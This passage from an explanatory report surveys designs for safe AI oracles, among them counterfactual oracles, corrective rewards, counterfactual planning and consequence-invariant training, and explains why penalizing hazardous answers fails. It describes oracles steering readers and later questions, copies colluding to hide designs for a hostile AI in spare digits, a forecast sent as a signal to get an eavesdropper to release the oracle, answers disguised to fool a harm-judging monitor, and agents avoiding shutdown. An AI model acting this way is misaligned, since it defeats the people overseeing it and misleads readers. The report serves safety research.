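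The counterfactual oracle is a case of the same formula. Let Z be the event that somebody reads the answer, and set *c* to zero. The oracle then acts as if nobody will ever read its answer. The erasure has to come from a random device that the oracle can't influence, because the method fails if the oracle can change the probability of Z.

Corrective rewards remove an agent's incentive to act now for the sake of later rewards. When the agent switches from one reward to another, it receives the most it could still have expected to earn under the old reward, minus what it now expects to earn under the new one. The robot that gave out extra wristbands would lose at the switch what the extra sales were expected to bring in, so it has no reason to prepare for the bar while it is working at the entrance. The same correction could separate an oracle's questions from one another. Once a question is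 closed, the oracle has nothing more to earn on it, so the correction cancels the reward it expects from later questions, and it would gain nothing by steering a reader towards easy ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent has no reason to preserve these corrections, because deleting them wouldn't change its expected reward. They suggest making the corrections slightly too generous, so that the agent would lose expected reward by deleting them.

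The size of the compensating reward also depends on when someone calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a study of whether machines that learn human preferences would accept being switched off, examines a simple version of Armstrong's earlier idea, utility indifference. In this version, the reward for shutting down equals what the system would expect to earn once it reached the point where people can switch it off. If it expects 5 points from there but 7 from a route that avoids that point, it takes the other route. The paper suggests setting the reward to what the system would expect to earn by avoiding shutdown altogether.

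All these methods make the agent indifferent only to the events the designers choose. For example, a robot that no longer cares whether people check its visitors still cares about drink sales. The calculations must also use the agent's own estimate of how the world works, even where that estimate is wrong.

### Cutting the path to the reward

A designer can draw the system as a diagram to see which stakes remain. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues use squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and arrows for causal links. The agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

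In ordinary supervised learning, the causal diagram has no arrow from the system's answer to its label, and the trained system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even in uses where they do. If engineers instead label stock forecasts with prices from after traders have responded, the forecasts affect their own labels, and self-fulfilling forecasts earn reward. The counterfactual oracle's twin diagram removes this influence, because the reward depends only on the copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer.

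Conclusions drawn from such a diagram are only reliable if its arrows are correct, and the diagram describes an agent that already knows how its surroundings work. BoMAI has to learn this. In the diagram of its locked room, nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect the rewards it is pursuing, but the agent could still learn a false model in which its effects on the outside world change those rewards. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with good properties isn't enough to establish that the agent will behave well.

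Holtman addresses this gap by drawing two diagrams, one of the learning world, in which the agent acts and collects data, and one of the planning world, a model inside the agent that it uses to choose its actions. The designers deliberately make the planning world inaccurate, and the agent performs in reality whatever action is best in that model. Holtman calls the agent indifferent to something in the planning world if no change to that thing's values would change the expected reward. To make an agent indifferent, the designers delete or redirect arrows in the planning world until no path from its decisions to its reward passes through the thing in question. Deleting the reward would also work, but it would make the agent useless.

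In Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle, the oracle's only action is to display text on a screen. In the planning world, people see a blank screen whatever the oracle displays. The oracle finds the text that best predicts what will happen in that world, then shows it to the real people. Real people never have to go without an answer, because the erasure happens only in the model.

The drawback is that the learning system has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen when its records contain no blank screens. The random erasures in the original design supply this evidence. Holtman suggests instead using records of occasions when people read an answer to a different question that revealed nothing about the present one. This would work for unrelated questions, but any relevant information in the other answer would affect the forecast of what happens when nobody has seen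 an answer.

Another difficulty is that the agent is indifferent only to the variable the designers disconnected. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent whose owners can change its goals through an input terminal. With the right arrows redirected, the agent has no reason to interfere with the terminal's signal. But the terminal's physical parts are still in the model, and the agent might take them apart for scrap metal. The owners therefore need to keep the terminal far from the factory and provide cheaper scrap nearby.

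Altering the planning world can also have odd results, because the modelled people react to the alteration. In one of Holtman's earlier simulations, they physically attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. Modelled people who only ever saw a blank screen might also behave strangely, and the oracle's forecasts would include that behaviour.

### Training that ignores what answers cause

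The designs so far take a system that pursues reward and set it up so that it gains nothing by interfering. LawZero, the research organisation behind the Scientist AI, instead hopes to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences. Bengio and colleagues' main requirement for training is that no signal may reward, penalise, rank or select a model because of the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are actual, predicted or desired.

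This rules out reinforcement learning in which a model is rewarded for the effects of its answers. Less obviously, it also limits how engineers choose among model versions, since they often save several during training and keep the best one. They must compare the versions on the fixed training data. They may not release them and keep the one whose forecasts turn out most accurate, because a version that made its own forecasts come true would have an advantage. If people later observe the effects of the model's answers, they may add these observations to a later model's training data as ordinary records.

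#### The formal definition

Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical test for a preference about the future, and theirs involves swapping possible futures for one another. They start from a prior, which assigns probabilities, before any data arrive, to all possible histories of the world. They then divide everything in those histories into the past, which contains the training data and whatever could have caused them, and the future, which contains the model's released answers and everything they lead to.

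A consequence shuffle, written σ, exchanges possible histories for one another under two conditions. It must leave the past as it is, and it must not change the prior probability of any event. Write Q(*y* | *x*) for the model's probability that *y* is true given *x*, and σ*y* for the event that *y* becomes after the shuffle. The model is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*)

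Suppose a fair coin toss after training will decide whether a red or a blue team wins a match. Swapping heads and tails turns every history in which red wins into an equally probable one in which blue wins, without changing the past. An invariant model must therefore give the two teams the same probability of winning.

The definition also covers the training objective, which must give the same score to a model and to its shuffled counterpart. An objective that gives extra marks to a model whose answers help the red team fails, because the counterpart helps the blue team by the same amount and gets no extra marks. Bengio and colleagues argue that any objective that rewards a model for bringing about preferred futures fails in the same way. How closely the mathematical property matches the plain ban remains a question for later work.

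They require the training process to be invariant, not the model at every stage. A model is almost certainly not invariant at the start, when its parameters are random, and a half-trained model makes lopsided errors. They admit the requirement is strong and hard to verify by watching a system's behaviour, but believe engineers can build an objective that meets it by design.

One way to follow the plain ban is to split the objective into two parts. The first learns causal explanations from past data. The second learns to forecast the future from those explanations, and a stop-gradient prevents forecast errors from changing the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet established whether this also satisfies the mathematical definition.

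#### Why the Bayesian posterior passes

The training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating the prior on the data. The posterior passes the test, and the proof is short. Let P be the prior and D the training data. The posterior probability of the shuffled event is

P(σ*y* | σ*x*, D) = P(σ*y*, σ*x*, D) / P(σ*x*, D)

The data belong to the past, so the shuffle doesn't change them, and σD can replace D on the right-hand side. The numerator and denominator are then prior probabilities of shuffled events, and shuffling doesn't change prior probabilities. The fraction therefore equals P(*y*, *x*, D) / P(*x*, D), which is the posterior probability of *y* given *x*.

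A model can pass the test without being accurate, for example by giving the same probability to every question. The proof shows that the training objective doesn't favor one future over another when the prior treats them alike. It doesn't show that a real training run gets close enough to that objective, which Bengio and colleagues address with a bound on the chance of producing a dangerous model.

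#### The random walk

Their main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of a step to the right equals the model's published forecast of that chance, except that forecasts below 1/4 count as 1/4 and those above 3/4 count as 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent, and the model could use this freedom to steer the marker. To bring it to position 5, the model could publish 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. The marker would drift towards 5 by half a step per move on average and then hover around it, and every forecast would be accurate.

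Now take the shuffle that swaps left and right. It flips the random numbers that drive the steps and replaces every published forecast *q* with 1 − *q*. It leaves the prior unchanged as long as the prior treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely. An invariant model must then satisfy

Q(right at *z*) = 1 − Q(right at −*z*)

An invariant model must publish 1/2 at position 0, and if it steers towards 5 at one position, it must steer equally towards −5 at the opposite position. For example, if it publishes 3/4 at position 3, it must publish 1/4 at position −3. The policy that steers towards 5 publishes 3/4 at all three positions, so no invariant model can follow it.

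Bengio and colleagues state two limits on this protection. First, the shuffle leaves position 0 where it is, so an invariant model may steer the marker there by publishing 1/4 everywhere to the right of 0 and 3/4 everywhere to the left. In a variant where the marker moves around a circle, they show that choosing its starting point at random after the model's release can close this gap. Every position then has equally probable counterparts, so an invariant model can't aim for any of them.

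Second, the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles map an outcome to a separate, equally probable alternative that the model's questions can describe. The paper does not analyse this, though it matters a great deal in practice. A founder's success and failure are opposites, but swapping them preserves the prior only if the rest of the world can change to match without altering any probabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that a valid shuffle usually must be a deep symmetry of the whole world, not a simple exchange of an event with its opposite. The definition is therefore strictest about arbitrary targets, such as position 5, and much looser about outcomes with no natural counterpart.

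#### Asking about the answer's own effects

The ban applies to how people select the model, not to what they ask it, so they may still train it to forecast the effects of its own answers. Questions about those effects use an intervention, written do(...), which sets a variable by action instead of observing it. If the founder learns that the oracle's forecast is 0.9, she has evidence that her firm is strong, but under do(answer = 0.9) the number is not evidence about the firm's past and affects only what her investors do next.

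In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview published by LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues would ask the model something like how likely an event would be if the model were to answer *q*, while allowing that it may give a different answer. People can ask this for many values of *q* without rewarding the model for any of them. If several answers are self-consistent, something outside the model has to choose among them, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the one that commits least about the future. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem, and the method's value for screening answers depends on that accuracy.

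### The designs compared

A hazard filter needs forecasts of what an answer would cause if people read it, so the final column shows whether each design can supply them.

| Design | The outcome being forecast | Later questions | Everything else in the world | Can people ask it about consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle, including its twin diagram | Indifferent, since only unread answers earn reward | Indifferent only if myopic | Indifferent within the episode, if the scorer is beyond its influence | Yes, but its forecasts leave out the effects of its own answer |
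| Low-bandwidth oracle | Not indifferent; safest when publication can't change the best answer | Indifferent only if its reward covers one answer | Not indifferent, but the list offers no means of escape | Yes, if the possible replies fit on a safe list |
| Boxed myopic agent | Indifferent in the long run, but not to the operator's opinion of the forecast | Indifferent | Indifferent in the long run to everything outside the room | Yes, but the operator must score the reply before any consequences occur |
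| Planner with a short horizon | Indifferent only if the outcome comes after the horizon | Indifferent to those after the horizon | Indifferent to effects after the horizon | Yes, for consequences within the horizon |
| Adjusted rewards | Indifferent if the disbelieved event is that somebody reads the answer | Indifferent if corrections cancel the expected gains | Indifferent only to the events that designers choose | Yes, except about the effects of the disbelieved event |
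| Counterfactual planning | Indifferent, since the model's people see a blank screen | Indifferent if planning stops at the scored outcome | Indifferent to whatever has no path to the reward | Yes, but its forecasts leave out the effects of its own answer |
| Consequence-invariant training | No training signal favours any outcome | No training signal favours any later question | No training signal favours any effect, but the formal test is weak where an outcome has no equally probable counterpart | Yes, including the effects of its own answer, though accuracy is an open problem |

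## Where indifference breaks down

Erasure makes the forecast for the unread world the answer that earns the most reward, but the read world may still influence the oracle's choice. A counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which it has no influence, but it isn't consequence-blind if it still considers how its answer affects the real world. Rubi and Johannes illustrate this distinction with a person whose friends ask who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their friends in the real world.

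An oracle can also be consequence-blind without being counterfactual. It might forecast the real world, including a forecast that some computer is about to publish, without recognizing that computer as itself. It would not aim to influence anyone, but it might still arrive at a self-consistent forecast by modelling a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on. Rubi and Johannes suggest ending the regress by replacing the oracle's own forecast in its model with a fixed stand-in, such as a simpler program's forecast. For the company in Armstrong's experiment that makes 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, a stand-in of 6 leaves the oracle only one possible answer, 7.8.

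Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind. Random erasure gives an oracle a reason to care only about unread episodes, but the oracle may still understand its situation perfectly well. This protects readers only while the unread episodes are free of the oracle's influence and the oracle has nothing else to gain.

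### Asking again

An erasure denies Alice an answer she wanted, so she will be tempted to break Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking again. Suppose that, after an erasure, she would ask one more oracle about the company and publish its answer of 6. The company would then make 7.8, so the first oracle, which forecasts what happens after an erasure, answers 7.8. If Alice instead keeps asking until an answer isn't erased, every oracle faces the same situation and gives the same answer, *x*. People eventually read *x*, and by the experiment's rule the company makes 4.2 + 0.6*x*. The answer has to match that profit, so *x* is 10.5, the self-consistent forecast, however rare erasures are. Asking again therefore defeats the design even if no oracle tries to manipulate Alice.

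Rubi and Johannes expect indifference to break down in practice, because operators want answers to all their questions and may rephrase a question whose answer was erased. Related questions can also leak information. For instance, erasure might hide an oracle's forecast of a company's profit while investors read its forecast of the company's sales. The oracle is then scored in a world it has influenced, and training pushes it towards self-consistent forecasts.

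### Two oracles and one company

Alice can follow the rule with her own oracle, but she doesn't control anyone else's. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, while expecting people to read the other's.

Suppose two such oracles, A and B, forecast the profit of the company that would make 6 with no published forecast, and investors react to a published forecast in the usual way. A's forecast of 6 is right only if B publishes nothing. If B publishes 6, A's best forecast is 7.8, and B's best reply is 8.88. The forecasts climb through the same series as when an oracle learns from published results, and each step closes 40% of the remaining gap to 10.5. At least one oracle has a better answer unless both forecast 10.5.

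Erasing only one answer doesn't correct the oracles. When A's answer is hidden, people still read B's 10.5, so the company makes about 10.5 and the automatic system scores A's forecast as accurate. Correction comes only from episodes in which both answers are erased. If each oracle has an independent 1% chance of erasure, the answer they settle on falls only from 10.5 to about 10.39.

If one random draw decides erasure for both oracles, so that their answers are always hidden together, the best forecast for each is 6 again. This repair requires the owners to cooperate, and it's unclear which other forecasters would have to join them. Rubi and Johannes point out that many existing systems make predictions, some of them self-fulfilling, and that people can make self-fulfilling forecasts without machines.

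In the company's case the result looks harmless, and investors may find 10.5 more useful than 6 because 10.5 is correct. Neither oracle steers anyone, since each takes the other's forecast as given. In the *Contest* thread, Christiano accepted that the normal way of training models leads to a self-consistent forecast, and asked why that was bad. He was worried about powerful optimisation that works against people, and he saw none here.

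The founder's case gives one answer to Christiano's question. Her chance of success has three self-consistent values, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.8 is unstable. Suppose the chance rises smoothly with the published forecast and would be 0.75 with no forecast. Two oracles replying to each other's forecasts, starting from 0.75, would move down step by step to 0.1. Starting from 0.85, they would move up to 0.9. In the first case, a firm that would probably have succeeded without the forecasts probably fails, even though neither oracle gains by ruining it.

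#### A world without oracles

Designers might try to avoid this by having an oracle forecast a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still have an important question, so they would build another oracle and ask it. If that oracle reasons in the same way, the forecasts form a chain that can end at a fixed point, even if the real world has only one oracle. A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post suggested having the oracle forecast a world in which, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read any oracle's forecast. People there would have no reason to build a replacement.

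A predictor may not accept evidence that people ignored it at face value. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how people might safely use systems that predict text and other data. People are unlikely to ignore powerful predictors, so the system may infer a stranger cause, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken control. A better method is for people to commit in advance to ignoring the predictor whenever a random number generator gives a certain rare result, and then to ask about the world in which it did. The commitment makes it less strange that people ignored the predictor. But the predictor can rely only on observations, so it might attribute a report of the rare result to somebody hacking the generator.

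Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes reach a similar view and say that nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world. Erasures can supply examples of unread answers, but nothing supplies examples of a world in which oracles are impossible. Forecasts of that world would also be less useful. That world might still produce good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

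### Steering the next question

An oracle that isn't myopic can gain by steering what people ask it later. If it earns points for accuracy, it does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, but if it loses points for errors, as under the squared-error penalty, it does best when people stop asking questions.

Erasure doesn't remove this stake, because people read most of today's answers, which can influence tomorrow's questions, and those questions may also be scored. Suppose an oracle shifts a forecast by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to its expected penalty if erasure hides the answer, and the shift leads readers to replace a later question whose expected penalty is 1 with one whose expected penalty is 0.5. The expected reduction in the later penalty is nearly fifty times the expected increase in today's. Making erasures rarer shrinks both by almost the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the incentive.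 Armstrong's suggestion of allowing only whole numbers raises the added penalty for a one-unit shift to 1, but three such easier questions would more than offset it.

The remedy is myopia. One reader of Rubi and Johannes's post thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and asked why the discussion needed anything else. The reply was that myopia was indeed more likely than not under the training described in the post, but that nothing in that training pushed towards it and nobody could guarantee it or test for it.

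### Oracles that cooperate with their copies

Even a myopic oracle may treat its answer as linked to those of its copies. Two copies of a program that receive the same input give the same output, so a copy that takes this into account can treat its own choice as settling both. Reasoning that counts such links as well as the effects a choice causes is called "acausal". Rubi and Johannes describe how it could defeat myopia. An oracle gives a slightly worse forecast because this is evidence that its past and future copies do the same, and each copy gains from the others' distortions.

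In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong applied the idea to the counterfactual oracle. Each of two oracles hides, in the least significant part of its answer, the design for a harmful AI that will reward the other oracle. If A's answer is erased but B's is not, people read B's answer and the AI comes into existence and gives A the maximum reward. If B's answer is erased instead, B gets the maximum reward.

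Whether an oracle hides a design can depend on how it reasons about copies of itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 1 after an erasure, that hiding the design adds 0.01, and that the harmful AI can reduce the penalty to zero by controlling the outcome. If each oracle's answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, two oracles that both hide a design each expect a penalty of about 0.01, while one that hides a design when the other stays honest expects 1.01. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to hide a design, because its message can help only the other oracle. An oracle that expects the other to choose as it does compares 0.01 with 1 and hides the design.

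Armstrong doesn't predict that capable oracles will do this automatically. Whether they do depends on how they make decisions, on their rewards and on people's security precautions. For this to happen, a message in a few spare digits must also be able to create a dangerous machine, the sort of pessimistic assumption that Armstrong made on purpose in his original model.

A comment on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a failure that needs no cooperation between oracles. One oracle forecasts stock prices and the other forecasts crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself. Suppose both forecasts encode the same harmful AI, which would manipulate prices and harvests to reproduce its own code. Each forecast is then correct for the world in which its own oracle never ran, because the other oracle's forecast would still produce the AI. The example shows that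 such a self-consistent pair could exist, but gives no reason to think that oracles starting from ordinary forecasts would arrive at it.

The commenter proposes that each oracle simulate a world in which its own algorithm returns nothing wherever anyone runs it, including inside other systems' models of it. The commenter compares this to a simulation that changes every calculation of the millionth digit of pi to give 7, so that even its maths books print a 7 there. The second oracle would then be alone in the first one's simulation and behave like a single counterfactual oracle. The difficulty is defining exactly what counts as running the same algorithm.

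### Goals that arise in training

The arguments for indifference concern what the reward favours, but a trained model may pursue something else. In the *Contest* thread, Christiano objected to inferring that a model won't manipulate people from the fact that manipulation earns no reward, and wanted an argument that training will find a model with the desired property. Evan Hubinger, also in the thread, expected most goal-directed systems produced by such training to care about more than the erased case. A system that cares about its copies' rewards could be almost impossible to distinguish, by its behaviour in training, from one that cares only about its own.

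Rubi and Johannes give another example of two aims that fit the same training data. An oracle could aim to give the forecast it judges most accurate when it answers, or it could aim for its forecast to prove accurate in the end. On historical records the two aims produce identical answers. But if an oracle with the second aim later had a chance to affect the outcome, it would have a reason to make its old forecast come true.

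There is also some reason for optimism. When several forecasts are self-consistent, an oracle that maximises its expected score picks the one with the most predictable outcome, as in the founder's case. An oracle that reports its own estimates does not favour predictable outcomes in this way. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce the second kind, because it is simpler. A proper scoring rule already gives the honest report the best score, so calculating how to raise the score further gains nothing in training.

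A long exchange under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* concerned whether training produces myopia. A commenter, Ofer, described an algorithm that looks at one episode at a time, replacing all the model's parameters with random ones if it fails and leaving them unchanged if it succeeds. After a long enough run, this should leave a model that succeeds in every future episode, which favours models that make future episodes easier. Judging one episode at a time therefore does not guarantee myopia.

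Most current models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error. Dai argued that this should discourage foresight, because a model that sacrifices accuracy now for later gains has a larger error now. Hubinger objected that some engineers train many models and keep those that do best across episodes, which rewards foresight directly. Even without such selection, he argued, models that look beyond the episode may be simpler and so easier to find in training. For instance, a model that learns to value later rewards within an episode might go on valuing them after it ends. Dai replied that an oracle that gives a single answer needn't have later steps within its episode. Dai's argument seems stronger for that kind of oracle, though neither tested it on a trained model.

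Changing the reward may not help. Hubinger proposed subtracting from each answer's penalty the average penalty of related answers, so that copies of an oracle couldn't all gain together. But the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer being penalized, so gradient descent would make the same adjustments with or without the subtraction. Hubinger acknowledged in the *Contest* thread that the proposal would work only if designers could already ensure that the trained system pursued the stated reward.

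Myopia would also leave the labels open to tampering. In the exchange that began with Turner's objection, Dai came to accept that even a model that minimises the real difference between its answer and the label might break out of its box and change the label. To avoid this, training would have to produce a model that reduces the error while acting as if it could not influence the label, even when it can. Dai called such a model "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, argue that dangerous predictors would be rare under a suitable training process.

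### Documents written to harm their reader

Even an oracle that is myopic, has no dealings with other oracles and pursues only the reward people gave it can hand Alice a dangerous text. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, where Armstrong announced the prizes, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle used it to report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Dai's entries proposed predicting the best posts on a research forum. A reader of the *Contest* thread asked what would happen if, in the world where the oracle's answer goes unread, another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. The oracle would predict them accurately, and Alice would read them.

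One reply suggested having the oracle predict a more secure forum, such as one inside a single research team. Another entry showed that the problem was more general. Its author proposed that people commit to writing, a week after any erasure, the most useful message they could to their past selves, and that the oracle predict that message. But if a hostile AI arose during that week in the unread world, it could write the message instead, and might use it to get people to build that AI sooner. If several oracles' forecast periods overlap, a hostile message could pass from each oracle to an earlier one and so reach the present from decades ahead. The author came to think that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers.

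Armstrong accepted that the problem was real and had no clean solution, but argued that the chain can only hasten a hostile AI, not create one, because if no such AI would arise in the unread world during any of the forecast periods, there is nobody to write the message. He also proposed ways to break the chain. Every oracle could forecast a world in which erasure hides all the oracles' answers during its forecast period, or everyone could agree on a date that no forecast period may cover. Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would also have to be willing to give something up in its own world for influence in another. The entry's author later suggested that, after an erasure, people stop using oracles for as long as the erased forecast would have covered, and compensate disappointed clients from "erasure insurance". These measures can stop a message from travelling back through many oracles,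 but they don't stop one oracle from passing on the words of a hostile author who is active within its own forecast period.

The better the document people ask for, the more likely a predictor is to attribute it to a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance that a hostile AI is already at work, and that this AI would certainly produce any document people asked for. If people would otherwise have a 50% chance of writing the document themselves, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 0.2%. If they would have only a 1-in-10,000 chance, as with a sudden breakthrough, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 91%.

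A predictor can be untrustworthy without being as capable as the author it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues note that nobody should trust a human researcher doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would, even though the researcher has only human abilities. They have little direct evidence that models attribute text to machines. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by attributing it to "an AI writer". When Hubinger and colleagues put the question of authorship at the beginning of the article, the model named someone called Sophia. The model had also been trained further, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

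The proposed remedies reduce the risk but make the answers less useful. People can ask only for work that humans could plausibly have done, or ask about a past in which powerful AI was less likely. Asking many small questions keeps each one plausible, but if each answer independently has a 1% chance of coming from a hostile author, people should expect about one such answer in every hundred. Restricting answers to proofs that a computer can check excludes most of what people want to know. These proofs can still contain hidden messages because, as a participant in the *Contest* thread observed, an author can add unnecessary steps to a correct proof. Another participant suggested accepting only the shortest proof, which would make it harder to hide anything.

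Even a well-meaning scientist's future paper could contain an information hazard, and an oracle that predicted the paper accurately would release the hazard before the scientist had discovered it. Indifference removes an oracle's motive to manipulate its readers, but it doesn't screen the oracle's answers for hazards.

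## Why a hazard penalty cannot simply be added to the reward

Suppose someone asks a counterfactual oracle for a way to break a widely used cipher, and the oracle can find one that works. It could describe the method or reply that it has no answer. Two facts determine which reply brings more reward:

1. How hazardous an answer is depends on what happens when people read it. A working attack does no damage until it reaches someone who would use it.
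2. The oracle earns nothing in episodes where people read its answer.

The reward never favours a safe answer over a hazardous one. In an erased episode, an automatic system tries the method on some test messages and rewards the oracle if it works, so a working method scores higher than "no answer". In a read episode, both replies get zero reward. The working method therefore has the higher expected reward, even if publishing it would let thieves empty half the country's bank accounts.

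The reward does not depend on how hazardous an answer is, even to break a tie between equally accurate answers. If a chemist asks for a solvent and two compounds would work equally well, one harmless and the other easy to turn into a poison, the oracle earns the same reward for naming either. It earns zero reward in any episode where its answer is read, so the reward gives it no incentive to manipulate its readers or to protect them.

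The operators could subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer does harm, but they would then have to decide in which episodes to apply it.

### Charging when nobody reads the answer

Suppose the operators keep the rule that only erased episodes count. Write H for the harm that follows an episode. The reward becomes

R = I_E × (S(F, o) − H)

In an erased episode the answer stays in the box, so any harm that follows would have happened with any other answer. If the penalty for harm after an erasure averages 5 points, every possible answer loses the same 5 points, and the best answer doesn't change. The penalty fails for the same reason the oracle can't influence F in an erased episode.

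A hazard penalty would matter when scoring an answer means putting it into practice. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. If the oracle designs the treatment, the test has to use its design, and a bad design could injure patients even though nobody has read the answer. But the penalty would cover only harm that the test can cause. If a compound passed the test and later helped a poisoner, the oracle would not be penalized. The oracle would also have a stake in how the test turns out, so it could gain by influencing the patients and staff involved.

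### Charging when people read the answer

The alternative is to penalize the oracle in read episodes, where the harm occurs, and this would deter it. Suppose that the oracle loses 1 point if it replies "no answer" to the cipher question in an erased episode, that it loses *h* points if it publishes the method in a read episode, and that one episode in a hundred is erased. Replying "no answer" then loses 0.01 points on average and avoids an average penalty of 0.99*h*, so it is the better choice whenever *h* is more than about 0.0101. A tiny penalty is enough because read episodes are 99 times as common as erased ones.

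Because of the same imbalance, even tiny penalties can distort ordinary forecasts. The following calculation is this report's own, based on Armstrong and O'Rourke's published reward formula.

Let *m* be the honest answer, which is the average profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast. Let *v* be the variance of that profit, ε the probability of erasure and *o* the oracle's answer. The score in an erased episode is the negative squared error. Suppose that higher forecasts do more harm, perhaps because they draw small savers into a risky share, and that in read episodes the operators charge *c* points for every unit of profit announced. The expected reward is

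−ε[(*m* − *o*)² + *v*] − (1 − ε)*co*

As *o* rises, this changes at the rate 2ε(*m* − *o*) − (1 − ε)*c*. The best answer is the one at which that rate is zero:

*o* = *m* − (1 − ε)*c* / 2ε

With an erasure probability of 0.01 and a charge of 0.1 per unit, the best answer is 4.95 below the honest one. The table shows the formula's results for the company that would make 6, with the charge still at 0.1.

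| Probability of erasure | Shortfall | Forecast announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.45 | 5.55 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.95 | −43.95 |

Without the penalty, the erasure rate did not affect the best answer, so Alice could make erasures as rare as she liked. Once the penalty is added, the forecasts get worse as she makes erasures rarer.

The operators could multiply the reward for accuracy by a hundred, which would cut the shortfall at one erasure in a hundred to about 0.05. But only the ratio of score to penalty matters, so the deterrent would weaken by the same factor, and silencing the oracle on the cipher question would take a penalty of about 1 point instead of 0.01. The distortion is also harder to detect than a missing answer, because a reader who sees a forecast of 1.05 can't tell whether the company is weak or the oracle is avoiding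 a penalty.

#### The motive to manipulate returns

The formula bases the penalty on the number announced, which is a simplification. Real harm depends on what readers do next, so a penalty for actual harm would give the oracle a reason to influence them. The oracle would gain if readers ignored a dangerous answer, but it would gain just as much if they failed to notice the damage, blamed something else for it or lost the power to impose the penalty.

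The penalty also makes release attractive again. Take the company that would make 6, with a variance of 1 and the same erasure rate and penalty as before. The oracle loses about 0.60 points on average with an honest forecast, nearly all of it from the penalty, and about 0.36 with the best distorted forecast, 1.05. Suppose that announcing 7 would lead the eavesdropper Eve to release the oracle, which could then make sure that nobody penalized it. The oracle would lose only 0.02 by announcing 7. Sending such a signal would be worthwhile even with an error of up to about 5.9. Under the original reward, the oracle loses an extra 0.01 by announcing 7 and gains nothing, because the episode has ended by the time Eve sees it.

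Operators who want to penalize harm also can't close the episode early. They have to keep it open until the harm could appear, which might take years for a broken cipher. During that time, the oracle would have something to gain from events outside the box.

#### A fine for dishonesty

Adding a second penalty for misreporting may not stop the oracle from distorting its forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) examines a similar remedy for a forecaster whose prediction changes the probability of the event it predicts. It proves that honest reporting is not optimal under any strictly proper scoring rule, however large the penalty for a discovered misreport, unless the honest probability is exactly 0, 1/2 or 1.

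In the company example, suppose the operators also fine the oracle, in read episodes, by the square of the gap between its forecast and the honest one. The shortfall drops from 4.95 to about 0.05. Heavier fines shrink it further but never remove it, because a small enough misstatement always reduces the harm charge by more than the fine. The reduction is proportional to the misstatement, while the fine is proportional to its square. The operators would also need to know the honest forecast to impose the fine, and that forecast is what they were asking the oracle for.

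### Charging for predicted harm

Operators could avoid read episodes entirely by penalizing predicted harm instead of actual harm. In an erased episode, an automatic judge inside the box would estimate the damage from publishing the answer and subtract it from the score.

Applying both the score and the penalty only after an erasure is a better repair, and so far it avoids the dilemma. Nothing that happens in a read episode affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence its readers. The erasure rate scales the score and the penalty equally, so it doesn't change the best forecast. If the judge subtracts 0.1 for each unit of profit announced, the best forecast is 0.05 below the honest one at any erasure rate.

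The penalty gives the oracle an incentive to influence the judge's assessment. A program that subtracts one number from another may well be beyond the oracle's influence, as the design requires, but a judge that reads prose and estimates its effects on society has far more weaknesses to exploit. If the oracle can describe the cipher attack in terms the judge doesn't recognise as dangerous, it keeps the full score. The reward then favours a disguised hazard over an obvious one, and people receive the answer most of the time.

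Current language models offer a mild parallel. Many developers train models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bengio and colleagues describe this as rewarding outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences, and they cite sycophancy, in which models give users unwarranted validation, as an existing example of misalignment. Sycophancy shows that a model can learn to please users at the expense of the truth, though it doesn't prove that a model would disguise a hazard.

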